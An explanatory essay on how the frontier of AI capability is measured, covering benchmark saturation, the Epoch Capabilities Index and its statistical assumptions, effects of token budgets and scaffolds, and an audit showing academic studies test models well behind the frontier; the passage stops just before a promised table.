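# Measuring the Global Frontier of AI Capability

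## What the frontier of AI capability means

The frontier of AI capability is the best performance that any AI system has reached by a given date. Researchers estimate it mainly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for marking the answers. A benchmark score, usually given as a percentage, measures how well one model did on those tasks under one set of conditions. For example, a score of 80% on GPQA Diamond describes one model's performance on 198 multiple-choice science questions. A claim about the frontier covers the whole field, so researchers must make several decisions to derive one from a list of scores.

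Forecasters want a field-wide measure so that they can extend its trend and notice when the trend changes. Ho, Denain and colleagues suggest watching for an acceleration as a sign that AI has begun to automate AI research in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (2025), a joint study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. In their simulations, they could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Regulators and auditors need a measure more immediately, because a rule for "the most capable models" works only if someone can identify those models. Some developers are considering a shared slowdown, and any limit they agree on has to refer to something each of them can measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one such measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Jared Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, replied twelve days later with his company's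 figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

Most of these systems are large language models, which developers train in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Kaplan names solving science problems and writing code among the skills learned this way. Reinforcement learning also contributes much to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a common capability index and o3 scored 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

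### Three things called "the frontier"

In symbols, the frontier at date *t* is

F(*t*) = max *c*(*m*), over all systems *m* in the set *S*(*t*),

where *S*(*t*) is the set of systems that count at that date and *c*(*m*) is the measured capability of system *m*. If old systems stay in the set, F can only rise or stand still. A frontier series, the record of F over time, therefore takes a step only when a new model beats everything before it, and the company responsible for one step may have nothing to do with the next.

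The formula treats *c*(*m*) as a single number. Models have many abilities, though, and once there are several tests the word "frontier" splits into different meanings. Suppose that three models take tests of coding, maths and vision:

| | Coding | Maths | Vision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 50 | 66.7 |
| Model B | 70 | 85 | 55 | 70 |
| Model C | 65 | 65 | 80 | 70 |
| Best score on each test | 90 | 85 | 80 | 85 |

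The frontier can mean the single model with the highest average score, a position B and C share here at 70. It can also mean the envelope, which is the best score on each test regardless of which model achieved it, here 90/85/80. No model in the table has all three of these scores, and none reaches the average of 85 in the bottom row.

The best average and the envelope can move separately. A new model that scores 75/75/75 raises the best average from 70 to 75 but leaves the envelope unchanged, because 75 beats none of the three records. A model that scores 95/40/40 averages 58.3 but raises the coding record from 90 to 95. Whether either release "advanced the frontier" depends on the question. A firm that wants one general assistant cares about the best single model. Someone who asks whether any AI can yet carry out a particular kind of cyberattack cares about the envelope, so the second model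 would worry them more.

Real models differ in this way. *KWBench* (2026), which tests whether models recognise what kind of problem a piece of office work poses, found that the leader, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 61 tasks and the runner-up, GPT-5.4, passed 47. They had only 26 of these tasks in common, so together they passed 82, about a third more than the leader alone. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) studied 21 models on 16 benchmarks and found that picking the best model for each question cut the error rate by 54% compared with using each benchmark's top model, at the same cost.

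That figure is an upper bound on what a user could get, because picking the model requires knowing in advance which one will be right. Taking the highest of several noisy scores also tends to overstate capability. If ten models all have a true score of 70 and each is measured with a random error of about 3 points, the highest reading will average about 74.6 purely by luck. *The Capability Frontier* corrects for this. A simple table of record scores does not, and the overstatement grows as it covers more models.

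Policy writing often treats the frontier as a group of models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it is at most a year behind the best results on a wide range of general benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, instead asks whether a model outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months. Under either definition, a developer can be at the frontier without ever having held a record. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, the ten best models in late 2025 came from several companies and were within about 0.2 units of one another. The leading edge rose by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap amounted to four or five months of progress.

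### The choices behind a measurement

Even after an analyst chooses one of these meanings, the formula still does not specify which systems belong to *S*, how hard testers try to get good performance out of them, which tasks make up *c*, or what scale *c* is measured on.

The choice of which systems to count matters most when developers hold models back. The public frontier includes only released models, while the internal frontier also includes unreleased ones, so it can never be lower. Outsiders normally see only the public frontier, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* begins by acknowledging that the public cannot see what happens inside the companies. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, uses a narrower set and defines the frontier as the most capable model publicly or commercially available when each study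 ran its tests. As a check, it also computes a "deployment frontier" that excludes any model priced at more than ten times the cheapest basic model of the day. Some selection also happens before any analysis, because Epoch AI prioritizes leading releases from the main laboratories when it decides what to test. This is sensible on a limited budget, but it means that a strong model from an unexpected place may enter the record late.

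Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, reasoning settings and computing budget that testers use to draw out what a model can do. It can shift a score by as much as a new model would. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual to work with. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. The gain was 0.3 points on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro and the medical test HealthBench.

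Those averages should be read with care because the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models. The protocol was also generous, because a model could submit repeatedly and any correct submission counted. In half of the runs, the model was told after each attempt whether it was right, and on Humanity's Last Exam this feedback nearly doubled the gain, from 8.3 points to 15.5. Still, newer models generally made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most later ones kept improving. Testing at a fixed budget will therefore tend to underrate the newest models most and make the frontier appear to advance more slowly than it does.

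A model's score also depends on the software around it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, switching the scaffold (the program that runs the model as an agent and supplies its tools) changed the result by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Testing all models under standard conditions makes the comparison fair, but some may score below their best. For its own index, Epoch AI instead takes each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort. This suits a measure of the best performance anyone can obtain, but testers have not worked equally hard to get the best result from each model.

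The choice of tasks can determine which model ranks first. The average in the table above gives each test the same weight. If coding counts double, model A moves from last place to first with 72.5, ahead of B at 70 and C at 68.75. Developers specialise enough for this to matter in practice. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall level would predict and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. They call this weak evidence, since it rests on a few benchmarks. But Epoch AI itself warns that a highly specialised model may get a low overall score despite being very capable in its own field. The 95/40/40 model is an example.

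Scale is the least visible of the four. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number represent equal differences in the thing measured. For example, a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as much warming as a rise from 20 to 30. Benchmark percentages don't necessarily work this way. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but as Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*, it would be absurd to conclude that she is 50% better. The last few points on a test may be the hardest to gain, the only ones with practical value, or neither.

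Averaging scores across tests can make even the order of the models depend on the scale. B and C both average 70 percent, but on a log-odds scale, which uses the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, B leads by 0.93 to 0.87. This is because log-odds give more weight to gains near the top, and B's 85 in maths is the highest score either model has. Neither scale is the true one. Lewis goes further and argues that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale, so the data can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. If he is right, any statement that the frontier has "sped up" or "slowed" depends on an assumption about the scale.

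### Saturation

Tracking the frontier over many years is also difficult because a benchmark separates models only while their scores are in the middle of its range. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near its maximum that the scores no longer tell them apart. Models that score near zero are just as hard to distinguish. Ho and colleagues note that the early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both get 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable, and that o1 and o3 would both be likely to get very high scores on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. Models now move through the middle of the range quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, on a benchmark that asks AI systems to reproduce research results, models went from a success rate of roughly 20% to saturation in fifteen months.

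*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined whether chance could explain the gap between top scores on 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, it divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio *R*, then computed an index, exp(−*R*²). The index is close to 1 when chance could easily explain the gap and close to 0 when it could not. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks, the index was at least 0.7, which the paper classes as high saturation.

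That "nearly half" depends on a technical decision. The researchers treat a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, so that a few enormous tests don't dominate. Suppose the best model scores 94% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth best scores 92%. If the test is treated as having 100 questions, its index is 0.74 and it is highly saturated. If all 10,000 are counted, the same gap is more than five standard errors wide and the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full question counts, the benchmarks kept much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five categories. The index also takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so a very hard test on which five models are all stuck at 30% can count as saturated. The researchers call this stagnation, and a new kind of model may end it.

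A benchmark's age was one of the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this difference alone was not statistically significant. Secret questions made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had them.

Saturation breaks a long record in more than one way. The line for the best score flattens just under 100% while the models go on improving, and a reader may take this for a slowdown in AI. Then the data stop. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, or on the mathematics test MATH-500. These happen to be the tests on which Indian models show their strongest results, so the published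 figures offer no direct comparison there. (A developer may have other reasons for leaving a test out, such as cost or marketing.)

A harder replacement test can distinguish between models again, but its scale has a different zero and different units. A score of 40% on the new test may represent more capability than 95% on the old one, but an analyst can't tell this from the two scores alone. Combining results from both tests requires models that have been evaluated on each and a rule for converting the scores to a common scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes this approach.

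## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single capability scale that Epoch AI, a research institute, fits to results from many benchmarks (41, according to its *Overview*). A model earns a higher ECI by doing well on harder tests. Epoch estimates each test's difficulty from the scores themselves, so nobody there has to judge it. The index puts models from 2023 and late 2026 on the same scale, even though hardly any single test could separate the weakest models from one another and also the strongest.

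### From overlapping scores to one scale

The method depends on models that have been tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose an old model, A, was tested only on an easy benchmark and scored 50%, while a new model, C, was tested only on a hard one and scored 60%. A and C can't be compared from those two scores alone. But if a third model, B, scored 80% on the easy benchmark and 20% on the hard one, its results show roughly how much harder the second benchmark is, which is enough to place A and C relative to each other.

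Putting numbers on these distances requires a rule that connects scores to capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses this one:

performance(m, b) = σ(α_b[C_m − D_b]) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b[C_m − D_b]))

Here C_m is the capability of model *m*, which Epoch publishes as its ECI, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function, σ, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A benchmark's difficulty is the ECI at which a model's expected score is 50%, because the bracket is then zero. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises around that point.

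The formula also gives capability and difficulty from scores, because the log-odds of success equal α_b[C_m − D_b]. Suppose both tests in the example have a slope of 0.1. A scored 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. B scored 80% on the same test, which is odds of 4 to 1. The logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing by the slope puts B 13.9 points above the easy test. B's 20% on the hard test likewise puts it 13.9 points below that test, so the hard test is 27.7 points harder than the easy one. C's 60% on the hard test puts it 4.1 points above that test, and therefore 31.8 points above A. The formula can then estimate scores for the tests that A and C never took, about 6% for A on the hard test and about 96% for C on the easy one.

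When only one model links the tests, any error in its scores carries over into the result. If B had scored 85% on the easy test, C's lead over A would have been 35.3 points. Real data contain many links, and a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores together. The slopes were assumed in the example, but in practice they have to be estimated, which requires results from several models on each benchmark.

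Statisticians call this family of methods item response theory. It comes from educational testing, where pupils who sat different exams need comparable marks, and it normally works question by question. The ECI instead treats a whole benchmark as one item with a partial mark because, as Ho and colleagues explain, results for individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would about double its weight, even though the models and questions were the same.

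### Slopes and saturation

Two of Epoch's benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. The first three rows below are Epoch's figures, and the last follows from the formula.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
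|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | over 99% |

A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near an ECI of 145 very well but soon stops separating stronger ones, while WeirdML separates models less sharply over a much wider range.

The last row matters because 174 was the highest ECI of any model in November 2026. A model at 169 should score 87% on WeirdML, about four percentage points less than a model at 174. On ARC-AGI, the model at 169 should score 99.3% and the model at 174 should score 99.8%, a difference that could come from a single question on a 200-question test. Around an ECI of 145, the same five-point difference corresponds to about 26 percentage points on ARC-AGI.

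*A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified model of the ECI to estimate this loss of precision for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A score of 50% on that tier would imply an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% would imply 176 ± 4. The uncertainty grows because the curve is only about a fifth as steep at 95% as at 50%, so the same random variation in a score produces about five times as much uncertainty about capability.

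Combining benchmarks therefore extends the record only as long as someone keeps supplying harder ones. But few models do well on a new benchmark at first, so most of its scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think this leads their method to somewhat overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. The leading models are the hardest to place on the scale, because the old benchmarks have become too easy for them and the difficulty of the new ones is still uncertain.

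### The Rosetta Stone paper

*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* describes the method behind the index and tests it on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The data come partly from Epoch's own evaluations, which use a consistent set-up, and partly from outside sources, which often don't. Ho and colleagues excluded models with results on fewer than four benchmarks. That left 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They used these scores to estimate 253 numbers (a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, less two that they fixed to set the scale), or about five scores per unknown.

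The fit reproduces the data fairly well, given that it describes each model with a single number. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81% of the variation between models on average, and on those with more than 25 it accounts for 71%. Some of the remaining variation may come from models with unusual strengths.

The main result is that the scores of successive record-holders rise in a nearly straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's rise is about the gap between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting (2.65). Based on the two models that anchor the ECI, one unit is worth between 24 and 29 ECI points. The formula contains no dates or computing power data, so the straight line is not built in. When the researchers refitted the formula to 100 random subsets of the benchmarks, the median rate was 0.54, and 95%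 of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The choice of period made more difference, as adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42.

They also looked for signs that developers tune their models to well-known tests. They compared nine recent benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had published a result with ten on which none had. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about two and a half months of progress at the trend rate. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size, so the difference was not statistically significant. With so few benchmarks, though, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

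The researchers simulated a population of models whose capabilities began to rise faster at a known date, and gave each model scores on a random quarter of 30 simulated benchmarks. They then fitted the index to these scores and fitted two connected straight lines to the record-holders, with the meeting point determined by the fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steeper than the first by a set factor. The detection time of two to three months for a doubling assumes moderate noise and a speed-up in all models. Detection took about four times as long on average when the noise was raised from half the baseline level to four times the baseline.

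The method also raised many false alarms. When the invented data contained no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If 10 of 100 periods contained a real doubling and the method caught all 10, it would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation. On the real record, it found a break in April 2024, after which the pace was 1.95 times as fast, just short of the twofold threshold they had set.

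### The Bayesian revision

In November 2026, Epoch moved the index to a Bayesian model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry and Álvarez, 2026) gives two reasons: better-justified estimates of uncertainty and direct comparisons between models. Epoch kept the same formula but changed how it estimates the formula's parameters from the scores.

A Bayesian model starts with a prior, which specifies how plausible each value is before any data are considered, and updates it with the data to produce a probability distribution. Epoch uses flat priors for capability and difficulty, so every value in a wide range starts out equally likely. The prior doesn't favor AI models that are new, expensive to train or made by a leading company. For slopes, the fit instead estimates from the data how much they tend to vary, and it pulls the estimate for a benchmark with few results towards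 a typical slope.

A model's published ECI is the average of its distribution, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. If the formula is right, the model's true position has a 90% chance of lying inside that interval.

In Epoch AI's record of successive leaders, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has an interval of 142.6 to 147.3, and OpenAI's o3, released about two weeks later, has one of 145.3 to 148.5. This overlap doesn't settle whether o3 advanced the frontier, because errors in the two estimates may be linked. If both models were tested on the same benchmark and the fit gets that benchmark's difficulty wrong, both estimates shift together. Comparing the models directly accounts for this. A Bayesian fit produces thousands of plausible sets of values, each with a number for every model, so an analyst can count how often o3 scores higher.

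The formula gives only relative positions. Expected scores would stay the same if every capability and difficulty rose by 10, or if all the distances doubled and all the slopes halved. Epoch therefore sets the zero and the unit with two anchor models, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* specifies GPT-5's medium reasoning setting. The anchors have no intervals, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. An error in the fitted distance between the anchors has a larger effect on models further above GPT-5. A model at 174 is 24 points above GPT-5, which is more than the 20 points between the anchors. If the fit had placed the anchors 5% too close together, that model's correct value would be about 173.

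Epoch gives each benchmark its own noise level rather than using a single margin of error for all scores. The noise is highest for scores near 50% and shrinks towards both ends, so if scores around 50% typically vary by five percentage points, scores around 95% vary by about two. This smaller variation partly offsets the loss of precision on a nearly saturated test. Under Epoch's assumption, a score of 95% leaves about 2.3 times as much uncertainty about capability as a score of 50%, compared with five times as much in the simplified model above.

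The ECI is sensitive to how Epoch handles perfect scores. The statistical distribution that Epoch uses for scores cannot produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch first changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. The curve relating ECI to benchmark score is almost flat near these extremes, so a small change in score corresponds to a large change in ECI. Taken alone, a score of 99% on ARC-AGI corresponds to an ECI of about 167, 99.9% to about 178 and 99.99% to about 189. Tim H (2026) raised this problem in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, less than two weeks after the revision. A model's other results limit the effect, but it matters more as the leading models get perfect scores on more tests.

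Epoch puts benchmark scores on a common scale from 0 to 1 and includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. If the model qualifies, Epoch uses all its scores, including those outside that range. The four-score minimum prevents a few uninformative results from deciding a model's position, and it increases the need for hard benchmarks. A model at 174 on the index would be expected to score above 90% on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI, so neither would count towards its four. A benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI would need a difficulty of at least about 163 to count.

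Epoch picks a model's best setting separately for each benchmark, so a model's entry can combine results from several settings. If a model scores 64% on one test at medium effort and 60% at high effort, and the reverse on another test, its entry uses 64% for both, which neither setting achieves. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent refit, gives each effort level its own entry, which is more useful to someone choosing a setting.

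### The record in November 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that this was above the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly matched it, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) ranks these two models at the top of the index. The record covers models that outsiders can test. Anthropic also keeps an in-house version of the index, the AECI, based on its own test results.

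Since September 2024, the frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year, so one point represents a little less than a month of progress. At that pace, Fable 5.2's lead over the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, represents a bit over four months. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra's ECI as 166, three points lower. Epoch fits all the data together, so new results or a new method can change a model's score even if nobody has retested it. A uniform upward shift would preserve the gaps between models, but anyone who compares a new score with one recorded months earlier could mistake a three-point revision for more than two months of progress.

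### What a point is worth

Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that ECI values are meaningful only in comparison with one another. It describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. If the trend becomes steeper, progress has sped up. Other quantities need not rise linearly with the index. When Epoch launched it, for example, a five-point rise corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans if a model can complete it about half the time.

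In the formula, "linear" means that each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. Ten points multiply the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI, whether a model goes from 100 to 110 or from 140 to 150. The formula doesn't show whether equal multiples of the odds represent equal gains in capability, and Lewis and Epoch disagree about this.

Lewis argues that the sizes of the intervals come from the curve Epoch assumes. Suppose three models score 50%, 70% and 90% on a benchmark. If scores rise in a straight line with capability, the two intervals between the models are equal. On the logistic curve, the second interval is 1.6 times as large as the first. The models are in the same order either way, and only the intervals change.

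The scores do not show which curve is right. Ho and colleagues also fitted a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. Both did about equally well at predicting scores left out of the fit. The researchers chose the logistic curve because they expected a gradual transition as tests go from too hard for a model to suitable to too easy. That expectation is reasonable, but it does not establish that equal steps on the scale are equal steps in capability.

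Lewis doesn't think a different curve would greatly change the overall picture. He found that ECI values have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a chart of ranks looks much like a chart of the index. He doesn't recommend ranks as a measure, because a company could then appear to make a burst of progress by releasing a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one.

He is more concerned about the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from a shift and a stretch. Without this assumption, the fit cannot separate a change in the models from a change in the tests. If scores rise faster on newer benchmarks than they did on older ones, the models may be improving faster, or the newer benchmarks may cover a narrower range of ability, so that the same improvement raises the score more. The slopes are meant to account for the second possibility, but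 they can do so correctly only if all the curves have the same basic shape. If each benchmark can have any rising curve of its own, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

Faulty questions are enough to break the assumption. Ho and colleagues note that errors in a benchmark can hold the best possible score below 100%. If one in ten questions on a test as steep as ARC-AGI has a wrong answer in the marking key, even a perfect model gets 90%. A model that scores 88% has then mastered almost everything the test can measure. But the formula treats the 88% as if the maximum were 100%, and places the model about 8.5 points lower than it would if it allowed for the true ceiling. At its recent pace, the frontier takes about seven months to rise that much.

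Designers of school tests have met similar problems when linking exams for successive school years into one scale. Depending on the method, the same pupils' progress can appear to speed up or slow down as they get older. These designers may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils to work with, while the ECI, according to Lewis, has around 50 benchmarks and 200 models, with most models tested on a minority of the benchmarks. Unlike exam designers, benchmark makers also design their tests to separate current models, so the tests change along with the models.

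Lewis is right that the fit cannot establish Epoch's claim of equal "impressiveness". Epoch could defend the claim as a convention that equal multiples of the odds count as equal progress, but that would not show that the gains were equal in any other sense. This matters less for large differences. A gap of 40 points spans many overlapping tests and would remain large under any plausible curve. The steady rise over several years is similarly secure, and it remained when benchmarks were randomly removed, although that check used the logistic curve throughout. A better test of a claimed change of pace would refit the whole record with several different curves, and with only the benchmarks that existed when each model came out, to see whether the change remains.

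Differences of a few points deserve much less weight. The credible intervals can be several points wide even if the curve is correct, and revisions have moved values by similar amounts. The near tie between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra is evidence that both belong to the leading group, but it is little help in deciding which is better.

A high ECI also doesn't correspond to a known level of ability at work. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. To make the index more concrete, Epoch AI plots the expected score on each benchmark at every ECI. For example, the expected score on WeirdML is 87% at an ECI of 169 and 91% at 174. Lewis's objection mostly doesn't apply to these percentages, because any curve that fits the WeirdML results closely would give nearly the same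 ones.

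## Studies that test one model and report on AI

Most published claims about what AI can do come from studies of a particular task, such as diagnosing patients from written cases or answering legal questions. The researchers test one or a few models, but in the abstract they often present the result as a finding about "AI" or "large language models" in general.

A study that tests one model and reports on AI is more likely to mislead when the model fails, because one model's score can only set a minimum for the frontier. If a two-year-old model passes a medical exam, at least one AI system can pass it. If it fails, a better model may already be able to pass.

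### The Frontier Lag audit

In *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor measured how far academic studies trail the public frontier. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM" and "ChatGPT", and found 112,303 records. They then used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to select papers that tested a named model and reported a numerical result, based on their titles and abstracts. It selected 18,574 papers, and for 4,766 of these the model also had access to the full text.

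Each paper's gap is the public frontier's ECI on the day of the test minus the ECI of the best model in the paper. For example, a study that tested only GPT-3.5 Turbo while GPT-4 was the best public model has a gap of 12.63 points.

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median gap equals about ten months of progress. About 17% of the papers tested the frontier model itself, and a quarter had a gap of at least 16.7 points. Of the five fields compared, education had the largest median gap, at 12.63 points, and scientific reasoning had the smallest, at 3.09.

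The gap grew by an average of 4.07 points a year, so the models in these studies improved at about two-thirds of the frontier's pace. The growth was uneven, with a median gap of 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 for 2025 onwards. The dip probably reflects GPT-4, which had become the most commonly tested model by early 2024 and was still close to the frontier during testing for many of that year's papers.

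A gap in points can widen even if researchers are no slower than before. With a constant delay of ten months, the gap would be about 6 points if the frontier rose by 7 points a year and about 12 if it rose by 14. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier's pace nearly doubled after April 2024, which could explain much of the gap's growth.

In medicine, however, the delay has also grown. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, examined 11,628 PubMed records and measured the time from the release of the newest model a study named to the study's publication. This rose from about four months in 2023 to eighteen in 2026. Randomised trials, which usually provide the strongest evidence about a treatment or tool, tested models typically about fourteen months older than those in other studies. In 62% of these trials, the developer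 had since discontinued the model's family.

### Old models, weaker versions and missing settings

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the problem into three parts: researchers test an old model, test a weaker version when a stronger one is available, or don't report the settings they used. Suppose a study tests a small model with an ECI of 135. The model's developer released a larger version at 142 in the same month, and the best public model is at 150. Of the 15-point gap between the tested model and the best one, 7 points come from choosing the smaller version and 8 from the age of the model family.

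Cost is one plausible reason for choosing a smaller model, since a frontier reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a cheaper one from the same developer. In 4,014 papers, the developer had released a stronger version before the test and within 90 days of the tested model's release. The median difference between the two versions was 12.63 points, but this figure mostly reflects one pair of models from 2023. Of these papers, 2,588 pair GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, whose recorded release dates are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4 one day earlier, which puts the pair outside the 90-day window and lowers the median to 8.54.

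Missing settings do not affect the gap in points. The audit assigns each model its full ECI, which reflects its best scores across settings, even if the study ran it with reasoning switched off. A study can therefore have a gap of zero and still have tested the model well below its best.

Few papers give readers enough information to check how the model was set up. Of 1,044 abstracts about reasoning models, 2.2% stated whether reasoning was switched on. Abstracts have little room for such details, but the share was still only 21.2% among 524 full papers. Of the full papers on models that can use tools, such as web search, 5.6% reported whether the model had them. Across all 3,052 papers, 36 disclosed every setting that applied to their model.

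An estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated their conclusions about AI as a category. DeepSeek labelled about 42% of abstracts this way, but a comparison with human coding showed that it missed about a quarter of such abstracts, so Gringras and Salahshoor corrected the figure upwards. The odds of this wording rose by 23% with each year of publication. The count doesn't distinguish general claims based on ten leading models from those based on a single cheap model, which have much weaker support.

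### How much settings change the result

The missing details matter because settings can greatly affect what a model achieves. The UK AI Security Institute measured the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take a skilled human. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the current frontier. With the higher limit, the frontier also appeared to advance about 60% faster over the past year.

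Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts them off first. AISI estimates that an AI agent needs thousands of tokens for a task a person could finish in a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. One of its tests simulates an attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

Testers sometimes set a low token limit deliberately. AISI has kept the 2.5-million-token limit in some tests because models without it succeeded too often for AISI to calculate how long a task they could handle. The 14-hour estimate is therefore near the top of the range these tasks can measure, and its exact value is less certain than the direction of the change.

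The scaffold can matter just as much. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds. GAIA tests general assistant work, such as searching the web and reading files. On its harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffold, compared with 6 points for GPT-5.5. The Opus figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had somewhat different tools from the other two, which may account for some of the difference.

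*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found almost no difference between scaffolds that were already good. It compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. When METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of its data, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of them, and Codex beat METR's scaffold for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

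Medicine, the subject of many of the audited papers, shows how much the effect depends on the setting. A larger token budget barely helped on HealthBench, but McFadyen and colleagues found that allowing repeated answers and counting the best one raised the success rate there by 14.2 percentage points. That gain overstates the benefit to a doctor, who wouldn't know which answer was best, and models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one.

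The effect varies so much that readers can't apply a standard correction to a paper that omits its settings. The same small token budget may barely lower a model's score in a medical study but hide most of what the model can do in a cybersecurity study.

### How firm the audit's numbers are

The size of the gap depends heavily on assumed test dates. Only 18.4% of the full papers stated when the researchers ran their tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The table shows how the results change with this assumption.

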